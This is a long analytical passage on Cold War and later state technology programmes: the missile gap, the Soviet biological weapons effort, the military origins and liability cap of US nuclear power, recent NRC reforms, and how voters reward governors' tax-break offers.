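In January 1960 Thomas Gates, then secretary of defence, told Congress that the forecasts would now show what the Soviet Union would probably build instead of the most it could build. On this basis, he said, there was no missile gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the basis had changed. Johnson and two other Democratic senators, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, campaigned for the presidency that year on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviet Union get ahead. Burkee (2004) reports that 47 per cent of Americans in 1960 believed the Soviet Union was ahead in making missiles and rockets. Kennedy said on television in October that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* contrasts this remark with the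 real figures. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap.

Eisenhower found it hard to rebut the claim of a missile gap. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that he could not prove the gap false without revealing how the United States spied on the Soviet Union, and that Vice President Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, refused to do so for the same reason. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the whole world knew about the U-2 after May 1960, and its photographs covered too little of the Soviet Union to prove anything about the rest.

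Eisenhower also faced a political difficulty, because a president who denied a real gap would have been blamed for a disaster, while a candidate who warned of a nonexistent one risked some embarrassment later. Naftali asked how any president without very good intelligence could call a foreign enemy's bluff and survive politically.

A few weeks after taking office, McNamara told reporters that there was a missile gap, but in America's favour. This embarrassed Kennedy but did him little harm. Republicans called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Within months of his inauguration, Kennedy nevertheless won two additional defence appropriations from Congress that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that the administration kept the myth alive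 to justify this build-up.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy knew there was no missile gap. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls Kennedy's reply to a question about the gap in February 1961 a lie, because CIA briefers had already told him during the campaign that there was none. Kennedy did receive a briefing, but the CIA director's preferred forecast in August 1960 was still 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Kennedy could therefore have learned that the Soviet force was tiny and still have believed that it would soon be large, though this explanation no longer held by the autumn of 1961.

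American satellites took their first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the following summer the pictures were good enough to show missile sites under construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department has published, forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

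### A thousand missiles all the same

American spending did not fall to match the new estimates. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers in the American force. The general in charge of the Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the Air Force reduced this to 3,000 before McNamara settled on 1,000.

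McNamara explained the choice in an interview published by the National Security Archive. Designing, buying and deploying a missile force took about seven years, so he estimated what the Soviet Union could build in that time and planned a force that could survive a Soviet attack and still retaliate. The Soviets built less than they could have, which left the United States with more missiles than it needed. McNamara believed this surplus eventually drove the Soviet Union into its own massive build-up, though Kaplan acknowledged that others think it would have happened anyway.

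McNamara had thus returned to the standard that Gates had abandoned, planning for what the Soviets could do instead of what they would probably do. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked McNamara after the gap had been disproved why they had to buy so many missiles. Naftali summarised the answer as political, since nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a major programme the next day and being ahead in four years.

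The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also miscalculated. In 1959 he decided to hold down military spending and invest more in consumer goods, and he boasted about missiles to hide the resulting weakness. He knew the boasts were working because a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates. But the boasts gave the Americans a reason to build more. When a Pentagon official publicly revealed in late 1961 that the United States was well ahead, Khrushchev became more aggressive, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

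### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the standard history, draws on interviews with former participants. It describes how Soviet leaders added to the existing military laboratories by setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used new genetic engineering techniques on dangerous microbes.

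Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak in the late 1980s. He also claimed that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year in wartime. Specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but other former participants confirm that the programme was very large. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that it cost billions of roubles and added nothing to the country's security.

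Alibek and others recalled their superiors telling them that the United States was cheating on the treaty. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. During the Cold War it used double agents to pass false information about American chemical weapons to Moscow, and the historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that a similar operation suggested a secret biological programme. It is unclear how much these operations influenced Soviet decisions. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was urging the leadership at the time to spend more on molecular biology, and the promise of new weapons was an effective argument. Soviet scientists, like the American Air Force, stood to gain from fear of a rival.

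In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues went there, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died of anthrax much farther along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

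All of this harm fell on Soviet citizens, which should make a leader weighing the costs and benefits more careful. But Soviet leaders faced no real elections and could hide the cause, so they suffered almost no consequences for the deaths. After the accident, the government moved work on anthrax weapons to Stepnogorsk, far from any large city, and built a bigger plant there.

The belief that the Americans were cheating lasted until the end. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. He saw disused buildings and concluded that the American programme had ended, but he later wrote that other officials still wanted the delegation to report the opposite. The Soviet programme was already in trouble for other reasons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and the British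 and American governments had pressed the Soviet leadership to close it. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, banned the work in 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas note that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that all of it had stopped.

### Whether these programmes were reasonable insurance

Defenders of such programmes usually argue that a government cannot wait for certainty. Kennedy said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country to "err on the side of security". Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals, which supports this argument. According to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, most American experts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

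The error in the missile forecasts was partly one of timing. In early 1960, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1962. A later estimate published by the State Department gives the same range for mid-1965. The Soviet force reached the predicted size about three years late, although the American build-up may have been one reason the Soviets built it.

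An example shows when the insurance argument works. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of building a weapon that would cost an unprepared country 100. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 10. A defence programme that costs 5 and would reduce the loss to 20 has an expected cost of 7 (5 + 0.1 × 20), so it is worth buying even though the threat will probably never appear. If new evidence cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the programme's expected cost is 6 and that of doing nothing is 5, so the government should cancel the programme.

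Unlike fire insurance, which does not make a fire more likely, a weapons programme can alarm the rival into building the weapon. If the programme raises the rival's chance of building from 10 to 40 per cent, its expected cost becomes 13, which is worse than doing nothing.

By this standard, the Manhattan Project was a reasonable precaution in 1942. Germany had the necessary scientists, the Allies could not tell what they were doing, and defeat by a nuclear-armed Germany would have been catastrophic. This argument weakened in late 1943 and no longer held within the next year and a half. Any defence of the project's final months has to rest on other grounds, such as ending the war with Japan.

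The missile programme is a harder case. In 1960 the Soviet Union might have been building hundreds of missiles, and McNamara's seven-year delay meant that the United States could not wait to find out. This argument was less convincing after September 1961. The new estimate suggested that even a simple Soviet launch complex took at least 18 months to build, and satellites could now monitor the construction. Eighteen months was much less than seven years, but the United States was already producing missiles, so it could have planned a smaller force and added to it if the Soviet force grew faster than expected. The satellites were also insurance, and unlike the missiles they did not threaten the Soviet Union.

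The Soviet biological weapons programme was not justified as a defence, even if its leaders sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A stock of anthrax does not protect anyone against an enemy's anthrax, as vaccines and antibiotics can. The Soviet Union also did not need biological weapons to deter an attack, since it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

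## Nuclear power: a civil industry that grew out of military demand

Military research can leave behind trained engineers, factories and working designs, which make one version of a civil technology much cheaper to adopt than its alternatives. American nuclear power began this way. The Manhattan Project left the country with reactors and uranium enrichment plants, and the US Navy then chose the type of reactor that most of the world's nuclear power stations still use.

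### The Navy's reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat. It needs a coolant to carry the heat away and a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they can split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both, which keeps it small. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water (made with a heavier form of hydrogen) absorb fewer neutrons and can run on natural uranium, but they are much bulkier.

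Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran the submarine reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull. The United States could already enrich uranium for bombs, so it could supply the fuel. Westinghouse built a light-water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover's team was also designing a larger version for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration cancelled that project in 1953, the team adapted the design for a civil power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had helped to develop the water-cooled reactor, later wrote that this type suited the Navy because it was compact and simple, and that it was not cheaper or safer than the alternatives.

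The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this head start had locked the civil industry into an inferior design. His argument depends on how quickly costs fall with manufacturing experience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of a reactor falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles, and that the first light-water reactor costs 100 while the first reactor of a better design costs 90. If the Navy pays for eight light-water reactors, the ninth costs about 72. A power company will then prefer light water to the better design at 90, and each new order widens the gap. If the Navy had bought eight of the better design instead, the ninth would have cost about 64. To switch to the better design, somebody would have to pay about 34 extra in total for the first four reactors before the fifth became the cheaper choice. No power company has much reason to do this, because its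 competitors would benefit too.

The manufacturers added to the lead by selling plants at a loss. In 1963 General Electric, which had also built reactors for the Navy, offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history. American utilities bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the capacity they ordered.

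The other designs may not have been better. Britain and France both built gas-cooled graphite reactors with generous state support. France gave up its version for light water in 1969, and Britain's second generation suffered long delays. Builders started work on the Dungeness B station in 1965, and it first supplied electricity in 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, but few other countries bought them. A defender of Cowan can fairly reply that engineers already had years of practice with light water when governments made these comparisons. But that makes the claim hard to test, since nobody can observe what the alternatives would have cost after the same amount of practice.

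Reactors may not get cheaper with practice. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French reactors became more expensive as France built more of them, even though the programme was unusually standardised. Jessica Lovering and colleagues replied in 2016 that costs had been stable or had fallen in some other countries, notably South Korea. If practice lowers costs only slightly, a naval head start could not have kept out a much better design for long.

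Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who doubt most accounts of lock-in, propose a stricter test. They count a lock-in as a real failure only if people could have known about the better choice at the time and switched for less than the switch was worth. There is good evidence that the Navy's choice helped light water win, but the evidence on how much society lost is weak, because utilities in the 1960s could not reliably know which design would turn out best. The alternatives had military origins too. Britain opened Calder Hall, its first nuclear power station, in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for bombs, and France's graphite reactors had a similar purpose.

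### A civil programme ahead of demand

In 1946 Congress gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, run by a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly and made the growth of a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. Energy demand did not explain the urgency, since forecasters in the early 1950s expected the country to want nuclear power eventually but saw no immediate need for it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the change in policy to the same Cold War thinking that had earlier led officials to keep the technology secret.

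American officials worried that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be the first to supply nuclear electricity. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. Officials also wanted to show that the technology had peaceful uses. That December, a few months after the first Soviet hydrogen device, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the force behind these weapons could become a great benefit to mankind. The gain from staying ahead of a rival, M in the leader's total, was therefore large even for a civilian reactor.

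Power companies felt less urgency, because they expected nuclear electricity to cost far more than electricity from coal for years to come. In January 1955 the AEC tried to attract them by offering free research in its national laboratories, money for their own research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. By August five groups had announced plants, two of them without government help. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought this too slow. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the government build six plants itself, since the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the AEC, which wanted private companies to build the plants, now had to show results quickly.

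The 1954 Act had also made the AEC responsible for safety, on top of making weapons and promoting civil reactors. The AEC therefore had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Its officials cared about safety, partly because an accident might have destroyed the industry. They also feared, as commissioner Willard Libby put it in 1955, that "unnecessary regulation" would kill it. Walker argues that they found it easier to assume engineers would solve the safety problems than to assume companies would build reactors.

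In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with light-water reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony while the commission was still considering the application. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it secret.

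In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this but said that waiting might "delay a very important program". The utilities still had to settle the safety questions before they could run the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

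### The cap on accident liability

Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, responded to the Lake Erie decision by proposing to make the advisory committee's reports public and to require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the plan, so Anderson attached it to a bill the AEC badly wanted, which would protect reactor owners from claims after an accident.

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but a 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. A company that built a reactor therefore risked everything it owned. Consolidated Edison refused to load fuel into its planned Indian Point plant near New York until the government solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was already building in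 Illinois.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million. The reactor owner owed nothing beyond that $560 million, although Congress could vote more money for the victims. The AEC had opposed naming a figure because nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident could cause, but Anderson did not want to give the industry unlimited cover and chose $500 million more or less arbitrarily.

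Congress later made the industry carry more of the risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024) explains. Each plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the extra cost, up to about $166 million per reactor. With 94 reactors, the insurance and shared payments together cover about $16.1 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. Reactors under 100 megawatts are outside this pool. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers the rest up to $560 million. Liability is capped at that amount, the same figure as in 1957, although prices have risen more than tenfold.

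Congress expected the nuclear industry to need the Price-Anderson Act for ten years. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

### What the cap is worth

This implicit subsidy is worth roughly the average yearly damage above the cap, which is hard to estimate because no American accident has come close to the cap. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments.

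Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of the subsidy from the liability limit. They used insurers' premiums for the first $160 million of cover to infer how likely insurers thought smaller accidents were, and took the probability of the worst accident from a government estimate. They fitted a smooth curve to both and used it to calculate the expected damage above the limit. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after 1988, when Congress had raised the limit to about $7 billion.

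Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, kept the method but argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Their correction would reduce the $22 million estimate to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study, uses engineers' estimates of accident risk instead of insurance premiums to value the subsidy at about $600,000 a year. The published working is inconsistent with that figure, because an accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year. Reaching $600,000 would require one such accident about every 830,000 years. The office's broader conclusion still holds, because even a subsidy of $6 million a year would be only about 1 per cent of the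 cost of electricity from a new plant.

| Estimate | Value per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction, after 1988 | $2.2–5.5 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $0.6 million |

Small differences in the probability of an accident cause large differences in the value of the cap. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage and the cap is $10 billion. If the chance of the accident is one in 10,000 a year, the cap is worth $9 million a year. If the chance is one in 10 million, the cap is worth $9,000 a year.

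The accident record does not settle the cap's value either. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The three-reactor disaster at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.3 billion. At one such accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the cap is worth about $2 million a year per reactor, close to the bottom of Heyes and Liston-Heyes's range. But this figure rests on a single accident, and it leaves out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design no Western regulator would have licensed.

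Anthony Heyes later disowned both academic estimates. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he explained that the method assumes insurers know the true risk and have set the right premium, when in fact they are as ignorant as everyone else.

Some people deny that the cap is a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the industry had received "no direct subsidy" through the Act. Heyes's counterargument is that a driver whose car insurance the government pays is better off even in a year without a crash. The post's stronger point is that, even without the cap, a company could lose no more than it was worth before it went bankrupt, so the victims of a very large accident might collect less than they would from the industry's shared fund. The subsidy is therefore smaller when measured against bankruptcy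 instead of full insurance.

The liability cap could be worth only a few million dollars a year on average and still have a decisive effect on investment, because nuclear executives in 1957 were worried about losing the whole company. The cap removed that fear, but it also weakened owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Owners would still lose an expensive reactor, but Heyes argued that the cap made safety depend more on the regulator, and that a cash payment would have helped the industry without weakening its incentives.

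### The dispute over emergency cooling

The reactors that utilities ordered in the late 1960s were up to five times as large as any then operating, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, its fuel might melt and break through the containment. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water after a pipe breaks. Engineers had hardly tested such systems. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but had moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, which it regarded as the reactor of the future.

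In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a model core nine inches long (a real one measured 144 inches), let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that the real systems would fail, but the result was alarming. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC published interim standards for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called them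 vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and afterwards made small but important changes to the standards.

Emergency cooling worked better than the early tests suggested. When the Idaho test reactor finally ran a full experiment in 1978, the water cooled the core more effectively than computer models had predicted. The result supported the AEC's optimism, but the agency had no good evidence for that optimism in 1971, partly because it had underfunded the experiment.

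Other disputes had already damaged the AEC's reputation. It had refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes, arguing that the law covered only radiation. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political battles.

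The Joint Committee's staff had considered a separate safety agency in 1956 but advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available. By the 1970s critics were objecting that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted. The final push came after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon, who wanted more reactors, asked Congress for an agency that could license plants faster. In 1974 Congress made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety and moved weapons and promotion to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

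### Submarines and power stations in Britain

Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling, researchers at the University of Sussex, argue that military demand still sustains civil nuclear power in Britain. The country's nuclear submarines require reactor engineers, specialised welders and factories that can make heavy components, but the Royal Navy orders too few submarines to keep them busy. A civil programme gives the same people and suppliers more work. Electricity customers pay for the civil programme through their bills, so its cost doesn't appear in the defence budget. If they are right, British electricity customers are subsidising the Royal Navy, whereas in the United States naval spending helped the civil industry.

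Part of the evidence for a military motive is a comparison of Britain with Germany, which had a stronger nuclear industry and poorer conditions for wind power. On economic grounds Britain should have been the one to give up nuclear power, yet Germany closed its reactors and Britain planned new ones. The proposed explanation is that Britain, unlike Germany, has nuclear submarines. But two countries are a small sample, Germany had a powerful anti-nuclear movement, and countries without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea and Finland, have also kept building reactors.

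Industry and government have confirmed part of the link. In 2017 Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors and wanted support for small civil ones, argued that a civil programme would relieve the Ministry of Defence of the burden of maintaining skills. That year MPs asked Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's most senior official, about the connection. He said the nation had an opportunity to build up its nuclear skills, and that this would take concerted government action. In its January 2024 plan for civil nuclear power, the government promised to look for ways to align the civil and defence programmes.

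Ministers have still justified new power stations, including Hinkley Point C in Somerset, by the need for reliable low-carbon electricity. Hinkley Point C's owners have a guaranteed price of £92.50 per megawatt-hour, in 2012 money, for 35 years. Official statements show that the government values the overlap with submarines, but not that it would have refused to support civil reactors without it.

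### New rules and new reasons in the United States

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. Its main supporters gave mitigating climate change as a primary goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation*. The Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society.

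In May 2025 President Trump went further, for different reasons. In the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), he accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the "domestic and geopolitical costs" of its caution. He wanted nuclear power to reduce dependence on rival countries and to supply industries such as artificial intelligence, and he set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. He ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, cut staff in some areas and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. He also ordered it to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC had withheld in 1956, to the legal minimum.

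Trump issued a second order the same day, the White House's *Executive Order 14299* (2025), on reactors for military bases, national laboratories and AI computing, and gave military need as the main reason for it. The order requires the Army to have a reactor running at a base in the United States by 30 September 2028. It also has the secretary of energy designate AI data centres at Energy Department sites as critical defence facilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). Data centres that might have counted as ordinary commercial customers therefore gain a military claim to electricity. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for very small reactors at its bases.

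These military projects may again give some designs a head start in the civil market. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse safety analyses and test data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy or Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that military data might be secret and that the departments might accept risks that a civil regulator would not. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed. But a company whose design the Army has paid to test can now apply for a civil licence with much of its evidence ready, while a company without an Army contract has to pay for its own tests.

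In November the NRC also set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, usually as part of an 18-month schedule for a new type of reactor. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers. That month it also narrowed the advisory committee's role, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

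Trump's order makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission, which comes close to restoring the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not pay for reactors or favour a design of its own. But it must now weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety, so its engineers' warnings could again compete with a national goal.

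The deadlines also make it harder for the NRC to cope with a shortage of staff. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, but its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The average construction permit review lengthened from a year to more than 18 months, longer than the current limit. In May 2026 Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

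The case for new reactors has one advantage over the case in 1954, because data centres now need electricity. That need is a reason to build reactors, but it does not show that any particular safety rule is unnecessary.

### Whether the old rules were too strict

Long before the demand for AI, critics argued that the NRC's rules were excessive. According to Trump's order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. Strict rules can also cause deaths, because a country that does not build a reactor may burn coal instead. A rule is too strict if it prevents fewer deaths from radiation than it causes by keeping coal plants open. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power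 had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fuels that pollute the air.

The AEC's damaged reputation led to some of the strictest rules. In 1968 most nuclear plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that the AEC allowed in waste water and less than 1 per cent of what it allowed in gases. The next year two scientists at one of its laboratories, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger, but in 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. A more trusted agency might have been able to defend the old limits.

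The assumption that harm is proportional to dose, even at very small doses, is harder to judge. Trump's order says it lacks a sound scientific basis. Some scientists agree that it overstates the danger, but most official radiation bodies still use it because the effects of very small doses are too hard to detect to support a different rule.

The fall in construction after 1978 is also weaker evidence against regulators than it seems. Electricity demand was growing more slowly by then, high interest rates made large projects expensive, and the Three Mile Island accident frightened the public. The Congressional Budget Office put design and licensing at about 5 per cent of the cost of electricity from a plant that repeats an existing design. Delays and changes to a half-built plant can cost far more than the licence, so this figure leaves out some of the cost of regulation. But Kemp and Van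 Doren (2022) of the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, concluded that a new nuclear plant would be a better private investment than a gas plant only if gas prices were high and the country had a carbon tax averaging at least $70 a tonne over 30 years. Faster licensing may be good policy, but it may still produce few reactors unless the government also pays for them, as the Army is now doing.

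## What voters and campaign donors reward

When a government pays for a reactor or a factory, a politician can announce the project within months and claim personal credit for it, and voters can see the building site. Voters cannot see an accident that a safety rule prevented. Elections can therefore push a leader to subsidise a risky technology even without a military rival, because they affect how much of the benefit, the cost and the later harm the leader counts (v, c and d in the leader's total).

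Politicians claim credit when they try to make voters see them as the cause of something welcome, such as a new factory. They pander when they choose a policy because voters like it, despite having reason to think it works badly. A governor who helps to win a good factory claims credit without pandering, but one who gives a tax break to a firm they know has already decided to come does both.

### Votes for a governor who tried

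According to *Pass the Bucks* (Jensen, Malesky and colleagues, 2014), politicians can pander with tax breaks only if voters believe that tax breaks attract firms, notice the offers, and cannot tell whether a particular offer changed a firm's decision. (This is Nathan Jensen, not the Jensen who modelled subsidies to AI developers.) In a 2005 survey, more than 70 per cent of American respondents thought tax incentives were a very important influence on where firms locate, although many economists have found that the influence is small. The governor wants the credit and the firm wants its next tax break, so neither has a reason to admit that the money was unnecessary, and voters have little chance of learning the truth about a particular deal.

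In October 2009 the researchers questioned 1,974 Americans in a national internet survey. Each respondent read that their state had competed with others for a new manufacturing plant that would create 1,000 jobs. The researchers randomly varied whether the state's tax package, which the governor supported, was larger than the other states' packages, and whether the state won the plant. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the governor. The table gives the researchers' statistical model estimates of the share who said "slightly" or "much" more likely.

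| Outcome | Package no larger than rivals' | Larger package |
|---|---|---|
| State lost the plant | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| State won the plant | 35.0% | 35.3% |

Winning the plant had the largest effect, about 20 points. The larger package added about 5.2 points if the state lost the plant, but almost nothing if it won. (The paper's text gives 42.7 per cent for a governor who won with a larger package, but that figure seems to leave out one term of the model, and the paper's table of effects implies 35.3.) Among political independents, the larger package added 10.7 points after a loss and 5.7 after a win, though the 5.7 is very uncertain. It had no clear effect on Democrats or Republicans.

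The offer mainly protected the governor from blame. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, respondents whose state lost the plant averaged 2.76 if the governor had not outbid the others and 2.95 if the governor had. A governor who tried and failed therefore ended up roughly where they would have been without a contest.

On these figures, a governor has a reason to make the offer even if it does not influence the firm. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of winning the plant. Without a larger package, about 20.7 per cent of voters would become more likely to support the governor. A larger package would raise that share to 24.3 per cent if the state's chances stayed the same, and to 25.9 per cent if they rose to 40 per cent. The governor would therefore get most of the gain without changing the firm's decision. The offer adds the most support when the firm goes elsewhere, and in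 that case the state pays nothing.

Five points in the survey do not mean five points in an election, because many people who say an event makes them slightly more likely to support a governor would have voted the same way anyway. The contest was hypothetical, and respondents read nothing about what else the state could have done with the money. The researchers defend this omission by arguing that governors announce tax breaks the same way. They also found that the bonus for a losing effort was statistically clear only in states where the governor's approval was below 50 per cent. They had not planned that analysis, but it fits the idea that an unpopular politician has the most to gain from being seen to act. Jensen and Malesky later extended the argument in a book, *Incentives to Pander* (2018), with voter surveys in Canada and Britain and data on tax breaks in Vietnam and Russia.

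### A field test with a real investor

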